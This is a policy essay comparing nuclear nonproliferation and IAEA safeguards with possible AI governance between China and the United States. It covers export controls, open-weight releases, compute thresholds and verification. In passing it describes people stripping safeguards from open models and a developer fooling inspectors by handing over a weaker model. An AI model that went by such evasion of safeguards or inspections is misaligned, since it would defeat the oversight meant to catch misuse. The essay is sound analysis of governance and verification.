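An American episode from June 2026 supports Qi's argument. According to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, President Trump issued an order on 2 June asking AI companies to submit models for a voluntary 30-day test before release. Anthropic then released its Fable model without submitting it. If Washington had promised Beijing that American companies would test their models first, one company's decision would have broken that promise within weeks.

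But the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable and the more powerful Mythos. It withdrew the restrictions only after about three weeks of talks with the company. A government can evidently act quickly against a developer on its territory that still holds the weights. Acting is harder when no government can easily identify the actors, or when the weights are already public.

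Qi also gives a reason to control more than the model itself. An AI tool for designing biological agents becomes most dangerous when laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. Governments that can't recall a model may still be able to supervise laboratories and sales of materials. Such supervision helps against biological weapons but much less against cyberattacks, which need few physical supplies.

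Lu Chuanying of Tongji University is more concerned with what happens after an attack. Lu argues that the AI used by non-state actors often comes from several sources, including open models, commercial platforms, anonymous communities and black markets, so authorities struggle to decide quickly who is responsible for which part. As a result, attackers escape punishment and the rules lose their power to deter.

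Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model with safeguards. An anonymous programmer removes them and posts the altered copy on a forum. A criminal gang buys a guide to using it, rents servers from an American cloud provider under a false name, and attacks hospitals in a third country. The developer, the programmer, the guide's seller and the cloud provider all contributed to the attack, but perhaps only the gang intended it, and the police may not know who the gang is.

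Lu thinks the economics make this worse. Anonymous groups benefit from freely available technology while the victims and their governments pay for the damage. States hesitate to take some actions because they care about their reputations and fear retaliation in kind. An untraceable gang has less to fear, so it may try things that a state would not. Many of the Cold War practices that advocates want to borrow for AI relied on each side knowing whom it was deterring.

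However, responsibility is blurred partly because of legal choices. Governments already make banks check their customers, even though a bank that handles a criminal's money may have no part in the crime. They could similarly give each company in the AI supply chain duties that apply before anyone commits an attack. Lu proposes similar duties that vary with an organisation's structure, technical ability, field of activity and level of risk.

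### How China binds its own developers

China already imposes many such duties. In the CISS report, Li Qiang (not the premier), a military-law specialist at China University of Political Science and Law, explains that China has no single AI act. It relies on general laws covering cybersecurity, data, personal information and biosecurity, on State Council regulations, and on ministry rules such as the interim measures for generative AI services. All are legally binding. Li counts companies, universities and hacker groups as non-state actors, so these rules apply to everyone the other contributors worry about.

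Developers and deployers of large models must monitor them and cooperate with regulators. Since 2024 the national internet regulator has run enforcement campaigns against harmful algorithms and the misuse of AI. Li cites Tencent and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, as examples of how companies respond. Tencent has tightened its checks on apps that use its platform, and Douyin runs simulated attacks to find weaknesses. Under rules issued in 2025, AI-generated content must carry visible or hidden labels, which can help investigators trace misuse.

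Other parts of the system depend on voluntary action. Eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices in response to a set of industry safety commitments, including safety teams, simulated attacks and emergency plans. By June 2025, China had 57 national and industry standards for AI safety. These standards and disclosures show that companies are paying attention to safety, but they don't measure how many dangerous requests a model will still answer.

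Li's account is strong evidence against the simple claim that AI companies are too independent for states to control. But the law may be less demanding than Li's list suggests. Li includes the 2025 amendment that brought AI into the Cybersecurity Law, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the new article creates no detailed compliance duties. It gives regulators a legal basis for later rules, some of which have followed. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao describes a shift towards more detailed requirements, including three regulatory developments in July 2026 on AI ethics, AI agents and systems that imitate human personalities.

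The Chinese state can also decide whether a model leaves the country. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

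All this fits Zheng's idea of making states answer for companies on their territory, but only until a model is released. After that, China can still enforce its laws against an app that serves Chinese users, but it is much harder to enforce them against someone abroad who runs the same model on a private server. If Chinese officials approve a release and that person misuses the model, those responsible on paper cannot stop the misuse.

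### How fast a model can spread

Su and Jia extend Hayes's contrast between nuclear and solar power, arguing that AI has to spread widely to be useful. A nuclear plant has a known purpose before anyone builds it, while much of AI's value appears only when people in many fields try it. A government that confined AI to a few approved sites would therefore lose much of the technology's benefit.

Copying makes AI spread more easily than either of Hayes's technologies. A factory needs more silicon, glass and labour for every additional solar panel. Once a company has trained a model, making another copy takes little more than storage and a network connection.

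A calculation shows the scale; it is an illustration and does not describe a particular theft or release. A model's weights are numbers, and a common format uses two bytes for each:

- 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes
- 2 trillion bytes × 8 bits = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

The 10-gigabit link in this example is fast for a home but ordinary for a data centre. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take about four and a half hours. The original would still be there, so the owner would not notice anything missing, whereas a plant operator might notice missing uranium.

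Real models are already larger than the one in the example. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill 5.6 terabytes and take about 75 minutes to copy over the same link. Lawfare reported that Moonshot withheld the weights at first and promised to release them on 27 July. Until the weights were public, the company or the Chinese government could still have cancelled the release.

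Such models can reach people quickly. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, puts Chinese models at 1 per cent of global AI workloads in late 2024 and 30 per cent by the end of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family, much of which is open-weight, had passed 700 million downloads. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one developer may download the same model many times. Still, the growth in the models' share of workloads was faster than the spread of any nuclear technology.

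Running a copied model is much harder than copying it. Webster notes that the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity, and that an attacker also needs expertise. When Anthropic used Mythos to find serious software flaws, it also relied on a skilled security team and a great deal of compute. A small group could run a smaller model or rent computing power, so some Chinese proposals focus on the cloud companies that rent it out.

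Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without getting its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Lawfare reported that in July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Chinese officials have also discussed stricter criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to FDD, which cites Reuters. Keeping weights secret therefore slows the spread of a capability but may not stop it.

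### DeepSeek and the dispute over export controls

Su and Jia think AI's spread makes nuclear-style export controls self-defeating. Their example is the AI diffusion framework that the United States issued in January 2025. They describe it as a total embargo on high-end chips, model weights and cloud services for countries including China, Russia and North Korea, and as an attempt to organise the world into Cold War blocs. They think such blockades push the target to develop its own substitutes.

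They cite as evidence DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight reasoning model drew worldwide attention that same month. They write that DeepSeek may not show that China has broken through the American blockade, but that its open-source approach shows the blockade is ineffective and leaves plenty of room for international cooperation.

The argument is convincing for model weights. An American rule can keep an American company's weights from a buyer in a third country, but the buyer can download a Chinese model instead. The argument is less convincing for chips, because DeepSeek's open release doesn't show how much better its models might have been with unrestricted access to American hardware. Reuters reports that the chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are narrowing the gap. Webster, citing a consensus in Silicon Valley, puts the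 leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the leading American ones.

However, chip controls may have encouraged open releases. Webster lists several reasons why Chinese start-ups publish weights, including publicity and investment, and adds that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve customers while training their next models. A developer needs fewer chips if other people run the model on their own machines. American controls could therefore slow the development of Chinese models but help the finished ones spread. This side effect has no real equivalent in nuclear controls.

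The rule Su and Jia cite was also narrower than they suggest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added controls on model weights, but only for the most advanced closed-weight models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary. Anyone could still publish weights openly. The chip licensing requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions.

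The rule never came fully into force. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. So the rule is not evidence that such controls work or backfire. DeepSeek had already developed its model under earlier American chip controls.

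Sun, a Tsinghua scholar writing in March 2026, uses the same rule to argue the opposite side. Sun accepts that current export controls serve mainly to win a technological competition, but thinks they also make it harder for unidentified users to obtain powerful models. Sun would therefore add highly capable models and key equipment to multilateral export controls, which have traditionally focused on physical goods.

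Sun presents the diffusion rule as a precedent without mentioning that Washington had dropped it ten months earlier. The essay also gives the wrong threshold. The number it prints, apparently meant as 10^28 operations, is a hundred times too high, because the rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26. The correct threshold would catch a good many more models. (How well anyone can measure training compute is a separate problem for inspectors.)

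Sun also wants cloud providers to check the background of customers who train large models, because a terrorist group could rent computing power instead of buying it, or train a model in a country with lax rules. Sun suggests borrowing from the American "validated end-user" programme, under which the Commerce Department approves trusted foreign buyers in advance. That programme mainly makes exports to approved companies easier, so governments would have to adapt it considerably to screen cloud customers. The checks would also be less effective against a group that modified an existing open model, because this takes far less computing power than training a large model from scratch and might not stand out.

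Sun doesn't name a multilateral body that could run the export controls. The choice of body matters because China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Sun mentions the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI for common safety standards, but China belongs to neither. A Chinese scholar can reasonably recommend joining or working with such bodies, but Beijing would first have to accept institutions that Western governments built.

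By October 2026 Beijing was drafting export controls of its own. The Commerce Ministry's proposal covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict the deployment abroad of models that contain controlled technology, but people overseas could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Public comment closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

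The draft gives some support to both sides of the Chinese dispute. Like Sun, the ministry treats export controls as a useful way to manage dangerous AI. But the controls don't cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This exclusion is consistent with Su and Jia's view that an open release can't be undone. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

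Protecting state secrets also seems to be a large part of the draft's purpose. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or critical information systems. Those bans would do little to stop a criminal who uses an ordinary open model. The Chinese rules, like the American ones, are also national measures, while Sun's argument depends on many countries applying similar rules together.

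Washington's brief restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 are better evidence for the backfire argument than the diffusion rule is. FDD favours tighter controls on chips, but it complains that Washington's sudden reversals damaged trust and drove more American companies to Chinese models. Customers could switch because they could download capable alternatives. Export controls on enriched uranium have rarely had that problem because there are so few suppliers.

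### Grading releases by capability

Xiao would focus on the decision to publish a model. Xiao takes seriously the usual objections to open weights, which are that users can remove safeguards, developers lose track of what happens to their models, and the technology spreads faster than rules can follow. But closed models can also be misused, and they concentrate power in a few large companies. Xiao attributes the danger to the rapid, uncontrolled spread of particular capabilities, not to openness itself.

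Under Xiao's proposal, developers could openly release models with general reasoning or programming ability, but would restrict models that had demonstrated capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or an advanced ability to deceive. Before publishing weights, a company would test how non-experts might misuse the model and consult outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It could then move in stages from research access to limited access to wider release, and delay releasing the weights if safety research wasn't ready.

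This follows part of the nonproliferation case, since some capabilities would stay limited to a few actors, but it is also compatible with Su and Jia's demand for flexible regulation. Sun asks developers to keep overseeing open models after release. Xiao's plan would work better because, as Xiao points out, developers usually can't see what users do with those models.

Programming ability would be hard to grade, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults can also help someone exploit them. Webster cites a US–UK government analysis that rated recent Chinese models well behind the top American ones in offensive cyber ability, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Xiao would allow the open release of models that assist with programming, so a regulator would still have to decide what level of programming ability makes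 a release dangerous.

Another difficulty is that testers may find a dangerous ability only after a model's weights are public. Xiao describes a December 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially available synthetic DNA. One of them was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published in July 2024. If Xiao's system had existed then, testers would have needed to find this ability before the release for the system to help. RAND reported it about seventeen months after the release.

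A graded system also allows measures short of a ban. Webster mentions removing dangerous information from training data and training a model to refuse certain requests. He thinks Chinese officials could decide that such precautions were enough. Once the weights are public, removing the information is likely to remain effective longer than training the model to refuse, though someone with the right data could put the information back.

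Companies might restrict releases for their own reasons. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own service, and Webster suspects it did so to win customers for its large cloud business. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models. A safety policy that relied on companies' business plans could change just as quickly, which is a reason for governments to set the grades themselves.

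Chinese regulators may have some extra time to act. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced models produce unexpected dangers, American developers will probably encounter them first because their models are ahead. Officials in Beijing could then delay a Chinese release or require specific safeguards. For this to work, American companies would have to report what went wrong, and Chinese regulators would have to act before a comparable model was public anywhere.

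## Could inspectors check AI as they check nuclear material?

A government that signs an AI agreement will want to know whether the other side is keeping it. The IAEA can usually check this for nuclear material, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium and inspectors can weigh both. Su and Jia argue that AI has no comparable material. Sun Chenghao, who wants more cooperation with Washington, also sees verification as an obstacle.

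### How safeguards account for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards start with a country's own records. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), every state with a safeguards agreement must run a national system to account for and control its nuclear material. The state declares its facilities and reports what each one holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then count items such as fuel assemblies, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

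The arithmetic is like a shop's stocktaking. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 109.5 kg, the missing half-kilogram is "material unaccounted for". Small gaps are normal because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. In a very large plant, though, a large loss could go unnoticed, since a 1 per cent error on 8 tonnes of plutonium is 80 kg.

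The IAEA therefore supplements counting with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what happens between visits. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists some of the ways an operator could deceive inspectors, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The agency uses a unit called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

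Even these numbers are disputed. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, repeats an earlier argument that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg.

Besides the quantity of nuclear material, the IAEA considers how long a state would need to turn it into bomb components, which helps determine how quickly the agency needs to detect a diversion. It estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

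This accounting would not reveal a plant that a government had never declared. After secret nuclear work was discovered in some countries that already had full safeguards, the IAEA spent much of the 1990s strengthening its system. In 1997 it adopted a model protocol under which states provide more information and access, and it now assesses each country's nuclear activities as a whole. The agency still accepts that "absolute assurance" is impossible, and aims for credible assurance and a risk of early detection high enough to deter cheating. An AI inspectorate shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

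### What would inspectors count?

Su and Jia think AI is easier to start developing and harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme needs scarce materials and visible plants, while AI is built from algorithms, data and compute.

They are right about algorithms and data. A researcher who remembers a better training method can take it to a new employer. Finished models are no easier to account for, because copying one leaves the original in place and an inventory would show nothing missing. The IAEA can also remove uranium from its records once a reactor has consumed it, but running a model doesn't use it up.

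Compute is different because advanced chips are physical objects, a small number of factories make most of them, and large data centres need so much power and cooling that they are difficult to hide. Su and Jia list integrated circuits among the things AI governance has to cover. They want to regulate the components through which AI spreads but don't specify them. If these include chips, the policy starts to resemble the control of nuclear material that Su and Jia reject as a model.

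A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre learn what the owner could do with them, but not what the owner has done. A laboratory can measure how far uranium has been enriched, whereas a chip that has spent three months training a dangerous model looks the same as one that has spent three months recommending products to shoppers. Inspectors would therefore also need evidence of use, such as operating logs, electricity records or the pattern of traffic between chips.

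Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the famous AI companies. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Much of the rest could in principle train models too.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This growth would help a register that covered only new chips. If total capacity grew at the same rate, chips sold before the register began would make up 40 per cent of the total after one year and 16 per cent after two. The IAEA also leaves out part of the supply chain, since its main procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

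But the old chips would still work, and whether that mattered would depend on what the agreement was meant to prevent. Governments might agree to limit how developers train models, set standards for how the models behave, or restrict what armed forces do with them. Writers on verification often treat these as one problem, although inspectors would need different evidence for each.

### Verifying a limit on training

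A training limit is the closest AI equivalent to nuclear safeguards. Suppose Beijing and Washington agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American diffusion rule, without telling the other side. A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for:

- One advanced chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, or perhaps 4 × 10^14 in real training.
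- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
- A developer with 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days.

A cluster of 30,000 chips uses as much electricity as a town. Hiding it would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible for a large state, and inspectors with access to the site could check whether it had run a single job for three months. Developers could divide the work between smaller sites, but moving large amounts of data between them would slow the training and leave another trace. Su and Jia therefore seem to exaggerate the contrast between visible nuclear plants and elusive AI.

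The threshold of 10^26 operations may be wrong. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year below that threshold. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less compute than the threshold. An agreement that relied on it would not have covered some of the most capable AI in the world.

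Within a day, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations") reported the disclosure and McCandlish's comments to Chinese readers. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected that progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much. He said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

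Lowering the threshold tenfold makes the inspectors' job much harder. In the calculation above, 3,000 chips would now be enough, and far more companies, universities and government departments have 3,000 chips than have 30,000. If algorithms keep improving, the threshold will have to fall again. By contrast, the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics and changes little from year to year, even though experts can disagree about whether the significant quantity should be 8 kg or 1 kg.

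Su and Jia raised a version of this objection more than a year before Anthropic's disclosure. They argue that several technical approaches to AI compete at any time, and that changes like the one that made compute scarce are hard to predict. A treaty that treats compute like uranium would depend on today's approach lasting.

Still, their objection doesn't make compute useless. McCandlish still considers it an important foundation of AI research and objects to rules that consider only the size of a single training run. Inspectors could look at a developer's total computing power, including what it uses for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a possible starting point because the company proposes to report how it allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. A limit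 on total compute would be harder to evade by splitting up a project, but it would also restrict ordinary business much more.

Chinese writers on the nuclear comparison have said more about why monitoring AI is difficult than about how to do it. Neither Su and Jia nor the contributors to the 2026 CISS collection set out a scheme for tracking chips, inspecting data centres or observing training runs. Sun comes fairly close by suggesting that cloud companies check customers who train large models, but these checks are meant to catch terrorists and would do little to reassure one government about another. Zheng Lefeng rules out quantitative limits.

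Politics may also discourage Chinese scholars from proposing a chip register. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and a full declaration would show Washington how many China had obtained and where its shortages were worst. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes this as a general problem with verification, in which each additional assurance may expose strategic information. The United States would also have reason to refuse, because inspectors who saw how a leading company used its chips might learn something about how it trained its models.

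### Verifying how a model behaves

Governments could test AI models instead of monitoring inputs such as compute. Under Xiao Qian's plan for graded releases, for example, the test is whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of how much compute went into it. Governments would not have to keep updating a compute threshold, but inspectors would need access to the model, preferably before its release.

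The most capable models may not be public. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("In a rare move, Anthropic publishes its loss curves and reveals three powerful internal models") drew attention to three points on the charts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The points represented unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders who tested only released products would not have known that it existed. It was like an undeclared nuclear plant, except that no law required Anthropic to declare it to an international inspector.

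In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a measure that might help, called pretraining loss. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it, and promise not to cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure means a better model. It reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as compute, so it is a more direct measure of the model itself than compute alone.

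Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

Inspectors also cannot measure a model's loss from outside the building. They would have to run the model on an agreed set of texts and verify that the developer had given them the right one. A developer could hand over a weaker model, much as a plant operator could fill a storage pond with dummy fuel.

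The closest thing so far to an inspection of a leading AI company is probably METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what had been removed.

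This shows that outsiders can examine an AI company closely and report something useful. But METR had access because the company agreed to it, whereas IAEA inspectors have a legal right of access. The redactions also suggest that findings about AI are harder to share than findings about nuclear material. An inspector can report that a plant is short of 8 kg of plutonium without teaching anyone how to build a bomb, but the evidence that an AI laboratory is advancing quickly may include the methods that a competitor needs to catch up. If Anthropic withholds such material from an American evaluator's readers, it is hard to imagine the company or the US government showing it to a team that includes Chinese officials. Chinese developers would presumably be just as reluctant.

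Inspectors must also know what to test for. Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that it is less clear how AI could cause a catastrophe than how nuclear technology could, and that states need to agree on what a danger is before they will act together against it. Su and Jia's idea of common ignorance leads to a similar conclusion, since a test can easily miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

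China and the United States could agree on a test for dangers that people can already describe, such as help with making a known pathogen. In the CISS collection, Xiao recommends joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. Such discussions would have to come before any inspection, because the two sides would first need to agree on which tests inspectors should use and what counts as failing them.

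### Verifying military use

Sun raises the problem of verification in discussing military AI, particularly where it involves nuclear weapons. Both governments consider their nuclear forces too sensitive to be very open about in the near future, and Sun thinks the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust make talks even harder. An English text from CISS makes the same argument. Sun advises building on principles the two sides already share rather than attempting deep military or technical cooperation straight away.

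Inspectors would struggle to verify a promise that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. They might watch an officer give the order in an exercise, but they would not know whether the officer had weighed the evidence or simply accepted a computer's recommendation. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and without one, inspectors couldn't treat the presence of AI as a violation. Qi explains that the problem goes well beyond who presses the button, and that AI enters at many points in a large system of people and machines. Inspectors would therefore have no single place to put a seal or a camera.

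Even with better access to the software, inspectors might not be able to verify how a military AI system will behave. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) surveys Chinese writing on military AI and reports a concern that these systems are "black boxes", which makes it difficult for either side to assess the basis of the other's AI decisions or predict what its systems will do. An operator could also load different software onto a drone the day after an inspector approved it.

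Militaries can use civilian models, which makes the boundary even harder to police. Yuan mentions Chinese military robot dogs that run on DeepSeek. An inspector who found a DeepSeek model on an army server would learn very little, because millions of civilians use DeepSeek's models too.

The IAEA is a less useful model for inspecting AI than its reputation suggests. Its safeguards don't cover how an army uses the weapons it has. Under the standard agreement, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine propulsion, by arrangement with the agency. The five nuclear-weapon states decide what to open to inspection, so an AI agency that followed this model would have little access to the Chinese and American armed forces.

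Bilateral arms control is a more useful model, because American and Soviet inspectors examined each other's missiles. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study of past agreements and their lessons for AI, points out that the methods used in arms control vary considerably in strength. The most promising targets are probably narrow and physical. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) judged a ban on all military uses of AI likely to be infeasible, but did not rule out limits on particular uses. For instance, a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines would concern objects that inspectors could count and look inside, unlike a promise to use AI "responsibly" in headquarters.

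Chinese scientists already work on the related problem of how to convince an inspector without revealing secrets. In April 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a paper on an AI system that distinguishes real nuclear warheads from decoys, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025). They developed it from a protocol that Chinese and American scientists had jointly proposed more than a decade earlier. One of the main difficulties was training and testing the system with sensitive nuclear data, including the specifications of real warheads.

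The system uses AI to verify warheads, but it can't verify AI. It shows that experts from the two countries have cooperated on verification even where secrecy is strictest. But a warhead's radioactive material gives off a physical signal, and a targeting program has nothing similar. Engineers would need another way to prove that the program running was the approved one, without revealing how it worked.

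Qi suggests a more modest future step, a limited exchange of information about testing, verification and the safety of algorithms. Each side already has some rules it could discuss. A Pentagon directive, for example, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. If the two militaries described such reviews to each other, each might be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. They would still have to take each other's results largely on trust.

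Governments can also limit a promise to the part they can check. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the disagreement between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of on-site inspections each year. The Americans wanted more than the three that Nikita Khrushchev had offered. That summer the two sides settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests. A similar compromise on AI might cover the largest data centres and a few kinds of weapon, and leave out most military software.

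## Does the American–Soviet experience carry over to the United States and China?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared to destroy each other, yet they worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Some advocates of the nuclear comparison take hope from this, reasoning that if two enemies could cooperate over a dangerous new technology then, China and the United States should be able to do the same over AI.

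The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated out of self-interest. Both preferred a world with few nuclear states, and both could press their allies to go along. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament conference in Geneva. For the experience to carry over, China and the United States would need a similar shared interest and similar influence over other countries.

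### The article that Su and Jia cite

Su and Jia cite the 2023 article by Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues for this argument, but the page they cite only reviews what foreign scholars had written about arms control between great powers and doesn't discuss the NPT.

One of those scholars, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, stressed how long arms control took. Washington and Moscow built their channels of communication, habits of restraint and shared rules over many years, which suggests that rivals would also need a long time to agree on AI. The German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer wanted the great powers to agree on basic limits quickly. They suggested a treaty restricting AI weapons, a non-binding code of conduct based on the laws of war, or a deal among the main powers on particular weapons, and thought governments could pursue all three at once.

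Zhu and colleagues urge the leading AI powers to agree on military restraint while they still can, and suggest that China and the United States discuss keeping AI out of nuclear command. They also doubt that either side would trust the other's promises while relations keep getting worse.

The journal received the article in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release and more than a year before OpenAI's leaders proposed their agency. The article is about weapons, so it offers little support for an inspectorate covering civilian AI. Su and Jia are therefore criticising a bolder claim than Zhu and colleagues made, since nonproliferation also requires other countries to give something up.

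### The "Cold War error"

Su and Jia use the term "Cold War error" for the argument that the American–Soviet experience carries over to the United States and China. They think historical analogies tempt people to notice what looks familiar in a new situation and ignore the rest. In this case, people reduce a world with several major powers to a contest between two.

Su and Jia also think the two relationships are very different. The American and Soviet blocs had almost no economic ties. They competed for global dominance, and a gain for one was usually a loss for the other. China and the United States depend on each other for trade, technology and supply chains, and both can gain at once. Zhu and colleagues report a similar argument about science, citing a study that found cutting research ties with China would greatly reduce how many papers American researchers publish.

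These differences don't obviously weaken the case for cooperation. If two hostile blocs with almost no trade could cooperate, two countries that trade heavily should find it easier. But Su and Jia warn that people who expect another Cold War may help bring one about by treating each technical advance and international standard as something their side has to win. They also argue that the separation between the blocs made it easier to stop nuclear technology from spreading, while today's economy is too connected for that. On this view, interdependence could help Beijing and Washington reach an agreement but make it harder for them to enforce it on everyone else.

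Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argues in *What is nuclear order?* (2026) that China and the United States never built a framework for nuclear stability like the American–Soviet one. China has long worried that its smaller arsenal might not survive an American first strike, and Washington has been unwilling to officially recognise a relationship based on mutual vulnerability. An AI agreement between them would therefore have no such framework to build on.

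The gap between the two arsenals also affects who should move first. At the 2026 NPT review conference, China's delegation called on the states with the largest arsenals to make further cuts to create the conditions for other nuclear powers to join in. If Chinese officials reasoned the same way about AI, they would expect the United States to accept limits first because it is ahead. American officials who want to keep that lead would probably refuse.

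### Two leaders and many participants

Su and Jia describe the NPT as the product of two dominant powers. They think AI needs a looser arrangement with many more participants, because AI governance has to cover technical standards and ethics as well as security. They think copying the nuclear system would encourage the great powers to take charge and exclude other countries and international organisations.

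AI governance already involves many participants. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, surveys them in the first issue of a serial from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). The G7, the G20, the BRICS countries and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation work on AI, and Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted international AI summits. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Li adds that some technology companies now hold power in areas that only governments used to control.

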